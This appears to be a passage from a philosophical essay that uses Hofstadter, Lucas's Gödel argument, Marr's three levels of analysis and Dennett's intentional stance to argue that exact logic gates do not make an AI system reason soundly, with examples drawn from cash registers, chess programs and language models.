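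The comparison slightly overstates the reliability of neurons, which are noisier than logic gates. Hofstadter says that even a dead neuron goes on functioning correctly, in the sense that its components still obey the laws of physics, but a burnt-out logic gate also meets that standard, which is much weaker than gate-level exactness. Still, the argument doesn't depend on neurons being perfect. If nobody thinks a false belief about Australia proves that a neuron has misfired, there is no reason to think faultless gates would rule out false beliefs in a machine.

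Hofstadter also suggested an answer to a question Turing had left open, which is where the meaning of outputs comes from. He held that symbols at a given level have meaning if they mirror some part of reality, at least loosely. Several levels of one system can mirror reality at once, and each then has its own standard of correctness. For example, the bits in an adding circuit can correctly mirror two numbers and their sum even when the sentence the program prints about the world is inaccurate.

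Hofstadter's argument also applies to people who belittle machines as merely logical. He saw no reason why reliable hardware could not support confusion, forgetting or the appreciation of beauty at a higher level. But he did not show that any machine of his time had such states, and reliable hardware is not evidence of them.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Immediately after this passage, Hofstadter turned the distinction against the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine can be a complete model of the human mind. Looking back on the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) recalls that he wrote the original in the wake of Turing's paper, to show that minds are not Turing machines, the abstract computers of Turing's theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument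 about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no one can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle.

The argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving formulas from them. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved this formula, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove it. The formula is therefore true, because it means that it is unprovable in the system.

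Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, everything the machine produces as true corresponds to a theorem of the resulting formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true, but we can see that the formula is true by following Gödel's reasoning from outside the system. Lucas concluded that for any such machine, a mind can do at least one thing that the machine cannot.

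Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel formula of its own. Turing had already considered a similar objection, based on his own theorem that every such machine will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. He replied that people often give wrong answers too, that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas thought the last reply missed the point, because he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. He argued that anyone who thinks a mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, and that one failure by that machine is enough to show the mind is something else.

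Hofstadter objected to the step from machines to formal systems in Lucas's argument. He accepted that a computer's hardware follows fixed rules. But Lucas wrote as if a machine's rules of inference had to be built in at that level too, and said that a machine which sometimes set modus ponens aside would barely qualify as a model for the mind. Hofstadter replied that AI programs can form analogies, mix up concepts and forget things while the hardware follows its rules without exception. He concluded that Lucas's argument applied only to the bottom level of these programs, and that their intelligence is not at that level.

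Gates that follow fixed rules don't guarantee that the statements a machine asserts are consistent, or that it derives them by valid rules. A computer in perfect working order will contradict itself if its program makes it print a statement and then its denial. Lucas came close to assuming otherwise when he replied to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that human beings are inconsistent machines. He answered that our contradictions are mistakes which correspond to "the occasional malfunctioning of a machine, not its normal scheme of operations".

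Lucas also rejected Putnam's suggestion because a single contradiction in an ordinary formal system makes every formula provable. An inconsistent machine could therefore prove any statement, whereas people do not accept every statement. He added that people try to remove contradictions they notice. Hofstadter answered that a contradiction spreads in this way only if the system's rules allow it, and a program that reasons more as people do need not have such rules. The landlady's inconsistent beliefs about Mr Smith's rent, for example, do not lead her to accept every other statement as true.

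Hofstadter's conclusion that the argument applies only to the hardware is too strong. For any fixed program and inputs, a mechanical procedure can list every arithmetical statement the program will ever assert, however loosely it reached them, by running the program and recording those statements. A logician can then take these statements as axioms and add the ordinary rules of logic. If the resulting system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem applies to it, and there is a true statement that the program will never assert. Lucas can therefore restate his argument at the behaviour level.

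Whether people can do any better is still disputed. To see that the Gödel formula is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Without that knowledge, she can say only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, which a strong enough machine can also prove. Lucas replied that a mind may rely on informal arguments for its own consistency, and must in any case assume it for thought to be possible. His critics doubt that such an assumption amounts to knowledge. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the journal that had published his paper, disputed his conclusion without defending the view that minds are machines, and compared the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". The distinction between levels cannot settle this part of the dispute, which is about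 what people can know of their own consistency or a machine's.

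## Marr's three levels of analysis

Hofstadter described a computer at two levels, its gates and its behaviour. The neuroscientist David Marr used a third level between these two, the procedure the machine follows. Marr came to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973 at the invitation of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and worked there on a theory of vision. He died in 1980, aged 35, and his book *Vision* was published in 1982.

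Marr thought that neuroscientists were learning a great deal about single nerve cells but very little about what circuits of these cells were for. He compared this to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, when the structure of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He held that a complex system of any kind can almost never be understood by simple extrapolation from its parts. Physicists, for example, describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without writing an equation for each particle. They then try to show that this description is consistent in principle with a description of the particles.

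### The levels and their questions

According to Marr, anyone who wants to understand an information-processing device completely has to answer questions at three levels.

- **Computational level:** What does the device compute, and why is that the right thing to compute for the task?
- **Algorithmic level:** How does the device represent its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure does it get from one to the other?
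- **Implementation level:** How does a physical device carry out that procedure?

A representation, in Marr's sense, is a system of symbols with rules for combining them. The number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal but not in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of two. The notation also affects which procedures are practical. For example, multiplication is harder in Roman numerals than in decimal.

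The name "computational level" is misleading because it sounds like a description of the computer. Marr used it for the task and the reason for doing it, and placed the computer itself at the implementation level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, warns of a further confusion with "computational functionalism", a theory about the information processing that Marr assigned to his algorithmic level. The paper calls Marr's top level "behavioural" instead. This level is close to Hofstadter's level of behaviour, except that Marr also wanted to know why the behaviour suits the task. Dennett's three "stances" are a similar division, but they are ways of predicting a system, whereas Marr's levels are kinds of question about it.

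Marr originally had four levels, which he called "nearly independent" in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976). The lowest level covered basic components, such as transistors and nerve cells. The next covered mechanisms such as adders, multipliers and memories, the third covered algorithms, and the top level was the theory of the whole computation. Marr and Poggio's memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* has the same list. *Vision* has no separate level for mechanisms and describes the remaining three as "coupled, but only loosely".

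### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Marr also asked why it should add rather than multiply, and found the answer in what shoppers expect.

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as buying the item.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
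3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr matched these rules to algebraic properties of addition and wrote that, by a mathematical theorem, these properties define it. The properties alone are not quite enough to define addition. For example, a register could cube every price, add the cubes and take the cube root of the result. This operation has all the algebraic properties on Marr's list, but it charges about 3.27 for two items priced at 2 and 3. The rule about piles, taken literally, makes Marr's claim correct. Separate payments add up, so a shopper who pays 2 and then 3 has paid 5, and a single bill for both items must also be 5.

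So the reason for adding comes from the shop. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that Marr's "why" always requires looking outside the device in this way. One of their examples is a group of brain cells that turns signals about the speed and direction of an eye movement into signals about the eye's position. The cells do this by integrating velocity, which means adding it up over time. Integration is the right operation because a real eye's position depends on its velocity in that way, so cells that factorized numbers instead would not get the eye to the right place.

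The algorithmic level describes the register's notation and procedure. Marr noted that cash registers usually work with decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure, despite having little physically in common with the register. Marr also mentioned a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It played noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

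Suppose a cash register multiplies prices instead of adding them. It charges 30 instead of 10 for items priced at 2, 3 and 5. It charges 1 for an empty basket, because a running product has to start from 1. A free carrier bag, entered at a price of 0, reduces the whole bill to 0. An engineer who checks the gates will find that they work exactly. A careless test of the bills might also miss the problem, since items priced at 1, 2 and 3 come to 6 whether the register adds or multiplies.

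The register obeys the rule about order, because 2 × 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3 × 2, but it breaks Marr's other three rules. A restaurant with 2 starters, 3 main courses and 5 desserts could use the same machine to calculate that a customer can order 30 different three-course meals. The machine multiplies correctly, but multiplication is the wrong operation for working out what a shopper owes.

A computational-level description of this register could be "it multiplies", which is true, or "it should add", which is what the shop needs. Bechtel and Shagrir find both kinds of description in the literature. On their reading, Marr wanted to describe the function a system actually computes, though in idealized form. Many later researchers who build Bayesian models of the mind describe the function a system ought to compute and assume that the real system comes close. The choice between these descriptions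 makes no difference for a well-designed cash register, but it matters a great deal for a machine that might be computing the wrong function.

### Where claims about AI belong

Claims about a machine need different evidence depending on their level.

| Claim | Level | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| "Every gate is exact" | Implementation | Measured outputs of the gates, compared with their truth tables |
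| "It carries digits when adding" | Algorithmic | The program or wiring, or traces of the procedure in the machine's timing and mistakes |
| "It computes the total owed" | Computational | Its bills for many different baskets, and a reason why the total owed is a sum |
| "It reasons soundly" | Computational, and partly algorithmic | Its conclusions on many problems, compared with what the evidence supports, and the steps by which it reached them |

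To find out whether a program that diagnoses measles reasons soundly, in the wide sense of reaching well-supported conclusions, we would first look at which diagnoses it gives for which symptoms. We could compare its diagnoses with later laboratory results, include patients with unusual combinations of symptoms, and check that irrelevant details, such as the spelling of the patient's name, do not affect the diagnosis. All of this is evidence at the computational level.

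Reasoning is a process, so the algorithmic level matters too. A program that looked up each patient in a stored list of correct diagnoses would diagnose those patients perfectly without reasoning about any of them. Testing it on new patients or inspecting its steps would reveal this. Testing the gates would not distinguish it from a program that weighs the symptoms properly, and could only rule out what Turing called an error of functioning.

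The computational and implementation levels can both describe things of any size. The online post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* points out that we can ask the same three questions about a whole processor, a circuit inside it, or a single logic gate: what it computes, by what algorithm, and in what hardware. A gate's truth table specifies what it computes.

"The gate follows a rule of logic" is therefore a computational-level claim about the gate. For a cash register or a chatbot, the same fact is a detail of implementation. The argument from exact hardware may sound convincing partly because its premise is about what a gate computes, even though its conclusion is about a chatbot.

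### Applying the levels to a language model

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) suggests studying language models at each of Marr's levels, with methods that cognitive scientists developed for studying people.

At the computational level, researchers start from the training objective, which for most of training is next-word prediction. Developers chose this objective and know exactly what it is, so researchers can use it to predict behaviour. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in a task where that ought not to matter. R. Thomas McCoy and others tested this on several models, including GPT-4, from 2023. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because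 people write "30" more often. It decoded 51 per cent of messages in a simple cipher when they were likely sentences and 13 per cent when they were unlikely strings of words. These scores are now of historical interest, but the method does not depend on them.

Ku and colleagues also compare models with formal rules, citing Marr's cash register as a precedent. One such rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening should add up to 1. GPT-4's probability judgments systematically broke rules of this kind, as people's do.

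At the algorithmic level, researchers have to infer the procedure a trained model uses, because no programmer wrote it. Psychologists similarly infer how people think from their mistakes and associations. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 answered cautiously and advised against stereotypes. But when asked to pair each word in a list with either "Julia" or "Ben", it often paired "home", "parent" and "wedding" with Julia, and "office", "management" and "salary" with Ben. Ku and colleagues conclude that the model had associations that did not show in its direct answers.

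A neural network's implementation level consists of its artificial neurons and the weights that connect them. Researchers can test whether part of the network contributes to a behaviour by replacing the activity there and checking whether the output changes. They have used this method to find induction heads, components that help a model learn from examples in the text it has just received.

An artificial neuron, however, is a piece of arithmetic that a person could do on paper, so Ku and colleagues' implementation level is still some way above the logic gates. They admit that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, begin with the gates. They observe that we understand the gates well, that the calculation turning input into output is well defined, and that we chose the training objective. Even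 so, researchers have failed to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the training data and the design.

One reason is that the computational level is much harder to state for a trained system. The designers of a cash register decide that the bill should be a sum, and then they wire up a circuit that adds. Unless somebody blunders, the function they aimed at, the function the machine computes and the function the shop wants are all the same. For a language model they may be three different functions:

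- The **training objective** is to predict human text and, in later training, to produce answers that human raters prefer.
- The **function learned** is whatever the finished weights actually do with any given input.
- The **task users want done** might be to get a true answer, a working program or a fair summary.

Suppose nine out of ten web pages that mention a myth repeat it as fact. A perfect predictor of those pages would usually repeat it too. It would then meet the first part of the training objective but mislead the user. Later training may correct this, but only as far as the raters can recognize the myth. The model may also have learned something other than the objective, because many functions fit the same training examples, just as 16 truth tables passed the same 12 tests of the circuit for comparing numbers.

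Ku and colleagues are right that the objective is one of the few things people understand well about a language model, but it describes the training more directly than it describes the model. Tomaso Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr, raised a related issue in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) when he proposed adding learning and evolution as levels above the computational one. His reason was that engineers who know how to train a machine to recognize objects can give it that ability without understanding which algorithms it uses. Keith Nishihara replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that learning might be better seen as having its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms.

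Nishihara's suggestion seems more useful for language models. On this view, the training objective describes what the training process is for, and we still have to find out separately what the trained model computes.

### Whether the levels are independent

Some neuroscientists object that Marr made the levels sound more independent than they are. Hardware limits which algorithms are practical, so they think nobody can work out how a brain solves a problem while ignoring what the brain is made of.

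Marr wrote that a brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas the number of connections in a conventional computer is comparable to the number of gates. The computer therefore has much less scope for doing many things at once, and often does better to take the steps one after another. Marr's 1976 paper discusses the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with a different algorithm than an engineer with a laser and photographic plates.

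Language models are a more recent case in which hardware had some influence on which algorithm succeeded. Keller and Eisenmann explain that earlier language networks read a text one word at a time, so their training could not be split efficiently into calculations that run at the same time. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, processes a whole passage at once, which is a great advantage on chips that can do huge numbers of multiplications simultaneously.

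Poggio wrote in *Marr's Approach to Vision* (1981) that a machine's physical properties only loosely constrain the information it processes, though the levels were not "hard and fast divisions". By 2012 he thought it was time to stress the connections between levels again, and he wanted theories of the brain to make predictions at several of them. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, defends Marr against the cruder reading that the levels have nothing to do with one another. Edelman argues that giving the computational level priority, as Marr did, helps us understand how vision could be done, but that someone who wants to know how a particular animal does it should let findings about the hardware influence the theory.

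Still, the levels constrain each other only loosely. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that describing a network with symbols and rules can be useful at the computational level even if the network's procedure contains nothing like them. A network might give correct sums, for example, without carrying digits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that several commentators on language models warn against inferring inner workings from behaviour, because a model can match what people do with sentences without processing them as people do.

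Bechtel and Shagrir accept that the levels constrain one another. The information available in the environment limits which algorithms are useful, and the available components may be unable to run some algorithms. They still keep the levels separate because each is used to answer a different question about the same mechanism. This reply seems fair, though the objection still has some value as advice to neuroscientists, who should not expect to guess the brain's algorithms without studying brains.

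But the objection does not help the argument from exact hardware, because a constraint only rules things out. A cash register with room for four digits cannot display a bill of 10,000, so its hardware limits what it can compute. Within that limit, it can add the prices, multiply them or charge every customer 7, and its gates can be equally exact in each case. Exact gates therefore do not make the bill correct, even though a broken gate can make it wrong. Showing that the bill is correct would also take something such as a proof that the circuit adds, together with Marr's reasons why a shop should add the prices.

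## Dennett's three stances and the assumption of rationality

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a strong chess computer could predict its next move, even though the computer may find better moves than the player can and its program may be too complicated to follow. He described three ways, which he called the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. Each relies on different assumptions, so each can fail for a different reason.

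### Three ways to predict a chess computer

From the physical stance, we predict what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, this would mean tracing the electrical effects of a keystroke through the whole machine until it prints a move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but was hopeless in practice because there are too many physical variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, when one simple fact is enough. For example, anyone can predict that a computer will not reply if it is unplugged or full of flood water. We assume nothing about what the machine is for, so we predict a malfunction in the same way as any other event. A prediction fails only if we have the physical facts or laws wrong, or miscalculate.

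From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and ask what each part is supposed to do. Someone who knows the chess program can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the move. This assumes that every part works, so the prediction fails if one breaks. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But we have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

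Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from their design. A player's best hope was to work out the machine's most reasonable move and expect it to make that move. A player who does this takes the intentional stance, treating the machine as having goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and information, such as where the pieces stand. Dennett was willing to call the information its beliefs and the goals its desires, and he called anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system. "Intentional" here is a technical term for the way beliefs and desires are about something, and does not mean "on purpose".

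The intentional stance often does not narrow a prediction in chess to a single move, but it is still useful for ruling moves out. A typical position allows many legal moves, and Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

The three stances can give three different predictions. Suppose a simple chess program always captures the most valuable piece it can, without considering the opponent's reply, and its queen can take a knight that a pawn protects. A player who adopts the intentional stance expects the program to leave the knight alone, because the pawn would then take the queen, which is worth about three knights. Someone who has read the program and adopts the design stance correctly expects the queen to take the knight. But if someone has just spilled coffee into the computer, both predictions may be wrong, and a person who noticed the spill and adopts the physical stance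 correctly predicts that the program will make no move.

Dennett saw no conflict in switching between the stances. He suggested the intentional stance for the machine's opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it.

### The two assumptions

In Dennett's intentional stance, the player assumes that the machine will function as designed and that "the design is optimal as well". By "optimal" he meant best for the machine's goals, given the rules of chess and the information it has. The cheap program satisfies the first assumption whenever the computer works, but it does not satisfy the second and will keep losing its queen.

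The argument from exact hardware uses evidence for the first assumption to support the second. Reliable gates are a good reason to expect a computer to carry out its program, but not to expect the program to lead to sensible moves or sound conclusions, because they will carry out a bad program just as accurately.

The second assumption needs separate evidence. For living things, Dennett found it in natural selection. He imagined explorers on a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and decay but otherwise look nothing like people. If the explorers have reason to think these creatures evolved by natural selection, they can work out which dangers and benefits matter to the creatures and predict that the creatures will usually respond appropriately, even without knowing what they are made of. For chess computers, the evidence was the skill of the programmers. Dennett took it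 as a measure of the programmers' success that such "precarious" predictions came true often enough to be useful.

Exact gates do not fully establish even the first assumption, because "as designed" is ambiguous. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) find two design stances in Dennett's writing. In the weaker one, we assume only that an object's parts have functions. In the stronger one, we also assume that a rational designer intended those functions. The two stances differ when people use things in ways the makers never planned. Dennett's examples include using an old iron as a doorstop and a mainframe computer as a boat anchor.

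When a program has a bug, a prediction based on its text can differ from one based on what the programmer intended. Suppose a chess programmer means to give the queen a value of 9 but types 1, the value of a pawn. The computer then trades its queen for a pawn, as a reader of the program's text would predict. Exact gates make the machine follow the program as written, so they support predictions based on the text but not those based on the programmer's intention.

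The designer's intentions are even less help with a language model. Its developers have intentions for the whole system, but nobody planned what each weight should do. When researchers attribute a function to part of a trained network, as they did with induction heads, they are using the weaker design stance. They have to test by experiment whether the part has that function, because no design specifies it.

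### Logic gates and Marr's levels

Dennett noted that a design can be described in more or less detail. The smallest parts in the description might be strategy generators and consequence testers, or multipliers and dividers, or "transistors and switches". In each case, the prediction relies on what the parts are for.

Calling part of a chip a logic gate already takes the design stance. From the physical stance, a chip contains only materials, voltages and currents, and no output is right or wrong. A truth table adds a standard by specifying which output the gate should give, and a burnt-out gate fails to meet it. To say that every gate is exact is to apply Dennett's first assumption, that the design functions properly, to its smallest parts.

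The stances may look like Marr's three levels under different names, but they divide up a machine differently.

| Stance | Nearest of Marr's levels | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Implementation | Marr asks how hardware carries out a procedure, so the parts already have jobs. The physical stance gives them none. |
| Design | Algorithmic | The design stance covers the program, but also single gates and switches, which Marr would place at the implementation level of a cash register. |
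| Intentional | Computational | Marr's level can describe a machine that does the wrong thing. The intentional stance predicts that it will do the right thing. |

The cash register that multiplies is an example of the mismatch in the last row. At Marr's computational level, we can correctly describe it as multiplying and explain why a shop needs addition. Someone who treats the register as a rational agent that wants to charge shoppers what they owe will wrongly predict that it adds the prices.

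The intentional stance also does not specify how a machine works. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) recounts Dennett's example of two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. One, Ruth, has internal processes that closely model Mary's. The other, Sally, has a quite different program and may pause or slip up where Mary would not. Even so, anyone who knows what Mary believes and wants can predict the ordinary actions of all three equally well.

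Successful predictions of behavior reveal little about the machinery that produces it. Dennett offered to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He expected the same of any Martians we could talk to. Winning the bet would show that mathematicians can multiply and want to give the right answer, but not how their brains do it.

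### Why Dennett ties belief to rationality

Dennett's theory seems to give another reason to think that AI will be rational. He held that to treat something as having beliefs is to assume that it is rational. People already explain what AI systems do by saying what the systems believe or want, and these explanations often help predict what will happen next. If the systems really have beliefs, they might seem bound to be rational.

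Dennett assumed rationality mainly because beliefs would otherwise be useless for prediction. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. We predict that it will go right by ascribing to it the beliefs that there is a cat on the left and that if there is a cat on the left, it had better not go left. We also have to assume that the mouse puts these two beliefs together. If it could hold both and still go to the cat, knowing its beliefs would not help us predict what it would do. In this sense, the mouse follows modus ponens, though we don't have to imagine it thinking about logic.

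Dennett's further reason concerns the evidence for beliefs. If a man is standing under a tree, that is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett thought we escape this circle by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

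Neither reason depends on logic gates, and both apply to mice and Martians as much as to computers. Anyone who reaches the conclusion this way has therefore abandoned the argument from hardware. These reasons also fall far short of guaranteeing that a system reasons well.

The assumption is only that the system acts rationally given its goals and information. Dennett explicitly allowed the information to include misinformation. If a faulty camera tells a chess computer that a bishop is a pawn, the most reasonable move given that information may be terrible on the actual board. The goals can also be strange. A chess program written to lose as fast as possible is still an intentional system, and its opponent should expect it to give away its pieces.

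Dennett does say which goals to expect of people. The basic ones in *True Believers* include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and a bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation. But this list suits creatures with biological needs, so we can't simply apply it to a machine. Dennett called a chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", since the computer is only a machine for playing chess.

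### Lowering or dropping the assumption

Dennett recommends assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downward "as circumstances dictate". A chess player begins with a high opinion of the computer and lowers it when the computer plays badly. After watching the cheap program lose its queen for a knight, he will start leaving protected knights where its queen can take them.

When a person does something unexpected, we usually first suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or cares about something we had overlooked. We question his reasoning only if these explanations fail.

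We can also make an exception for one kind of reasoning and still assume the rest is rational. Dennett imagined a creature that follows modus ponens on some subjects but not on others. We could still predict it by using a separate rule of inference for each subject on which it reasons properly. But every exception makes the intentional stance more cumbersome. If there are too many, it becomes easier to drop the assumption of rationality, find out how the creature works, and predict it from its design.

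So describing an AI system as having beliefs does not show that it is rational. We assume that it is rational in order to predict its behavior, then learn from the results how far the assumption was justified. If a system reasoned badly enough, Dennett's theory would count against its having definite beliefs, but would not make its reasoning any better.

Dennett applied this to people too. *True Believers* accepts that no one is perfectly rational. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. Dennett compared trying to say what such a person believes to trying to draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

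Dennett also warned that the intentional stance takes rationality for granted and so cannot explain it. When a scientist says that one part of the brain sends a message to another, the explanation assumes that something understands the message. Dennett called this assumption a "loan of intelligence". The scientist must still show how parts that understand nothing can do the work. Explaining a computer's good conclusions by calling the computer logical relies on a similar assumption. A logic gate does not understand logic, so the explanation still has to show how an arrangement of gates produces good conclusions.

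### Stich's objection and Dennett's replies

In an essay first published in 1981, Stich objected that people have beliefs and desires but are plainly not ideally rational. He described an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his spacecraft into a spin. We might explain the error by saying that the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or that he could see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, and both involve a mistake that an ideally rational system could not make.

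The same is true of desires. Smith knows that a taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants a chocolate bar, so he buys and eats one. Brown spends his holiday hunting for a desert spider to add to his collection, although he dislikes hot weather and doesn't find spiders pretty. Brown isn't exactly irrational, but it would be odd to say he ought to want the spider. If people had only the beliefs and desires they ought to have, we could not describe Smith or Brown in these ways.

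Stich added that the scientific study of human reasoning would become incoherent, because psychologists look for the very mistakes that the ideal rules out, such as people's answers to the cab problem. In another essay, *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich says that much of what the experimenters have found would appall Aristotle, who thought that man was a rational animal.

Stich found two possible answers in Dennett's work. One, which he called the "hard line", is to keep the ideal of perfect rationality and accept that talk of belief starts to break down when people fall short of it. Stich replied with the case of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. On Dennett's account, the customer should first wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or wants to cheat him. Stich would first think that the boy is not yet very good at sums.

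The other answer, the "soft line", allows for imperfect intentional systems with particular weaknesses in memory or reasoning. Psychologists could test which of these systems best predicts a given person's behavior. Stich preferred this answer, but Dennett had already expressed doubts about building mistakes into the theory of belief. He compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to a certain number of illegal moves would count as legal. If the members of a club of poor players average three illegal moves per game without noticing, they are still playing ordinary chess and breaking its rules, rather than playing a different game that allows three illegal moves.

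The comparison helps answer the argument that AI must be rational if it has beliefs. The rules of chess apply to the club's members even though they break them. Similarly, if an AI system has beliefs, we can criticize it for contradicting itself or ignoring the evidence. The fact that these standards apply to it does not show that it meets them.

Dennett later moved some way towards the soft line. In a passage that Stich quotes from *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, he granted that people work out their neighbours' beliefs partly from their experience of how people think, and not only from an ideal of rationality. But he insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of what it is rational to believe and want.

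In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett returned to the lemonade stand and asked what would happen when the customer pointed out the mistake. The boy would probably be surprised, blush, apologize and hand over the two cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, and an apology because we think he doesn't want to cheat. We can therefore make sense of his mistake only if we attribute mostly reasonable beliefs and desires to him. Dennett also denied that being rational means believing everything one's beliefs imply, or never being inconsistent.

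This is a fair defence of treating the boy as a believer. But if someone can have beliefs and still get a simple sum wrong, having beliefs doesn't guarantee that any particular conclusion is right, and the argument about AI would need that guarantee.

Cherniak (1981) argues in *Minimal Rationality* that a creature must be minimally rational to count as having beliefs and desires, but that its ability to make deductions can be less than perfect. Some philosophers reject even this minimal requirement.

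Stich also attacked Dennett's appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and these need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Training an AI system similarly favours false answers when human raters reward them for sounding right.

In Stich's own theory, we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal of rationality. When we say that Anna believes the shop is shut, we mean that her state of mind is similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely, "The shop is shut". Part of the similarity is that she would draw roughly the same conclusions from it as we would. We can therefore still ascribe beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes, such as a slip in arithmetic. But if someone's reasoning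 is very unlike ours, we no longer know how to describe what he believes.

### Language models as believers

Dennett's theory is a form of interpretationism, the view that what someone believes and wants depends on the best interpretation of how he behaves. According to *True Believers*, a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by the intentional strategy. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss a 1987 article in which Dennett described a consensus he saw emerging among such theories, that beliefs strictly speaking do not exist but we cannot in practice do without talking about them. He had sounded less sceptical in *True Believers*, where he wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

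The intentional stance counts as working only if we learn something new from it. Dennett joked that his lectern might believe it stood at the centre of the civilized world and want above all to stay there. Treating the lectern this way correctly predicts that it will not move, but everybody already knew that.

The intentional stance is much more useful for a chatbot than for the lectern. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her meeting in Leeds has moved from Tuesday to Thursday and asks it to plan her journey. We can predict that it will suggest trains for Thursday, because it has the information and its goal is to help her. Nobody could work this out by hand from billions of weights. By Dennett's test, this is a reason to treat the chatbot as an intentional system.

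The same stance can fail on another task. GPT-4, for example, counted letters much more accurately when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. If we assumed that GPT-4 could count and that it wanted to answer correctly, we would expect similar scores. We can explain the difference only from the design stance, by noting that GPT-4 learned to predict text. On Dennett's approach, we should lower our estimate of its rationality in counting, and perhaps keep a higher one for planning journeys. On Stich's approach, we might also hesitate to say that GPT-4 believed its wrong answers, because people don't miscount in this way.

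The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what the systems do, such as answering questions, rather than from interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They argue that these descriptions imply these mental states, since answering a question implies knowing something and knowing it implies believing it. Critics object that the systems invent facts and make mistakes in reasoning. Cappelen and Dever reply that people make mistakes too and still have beliefs. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if a system can have beliefs without reasoning soundly.

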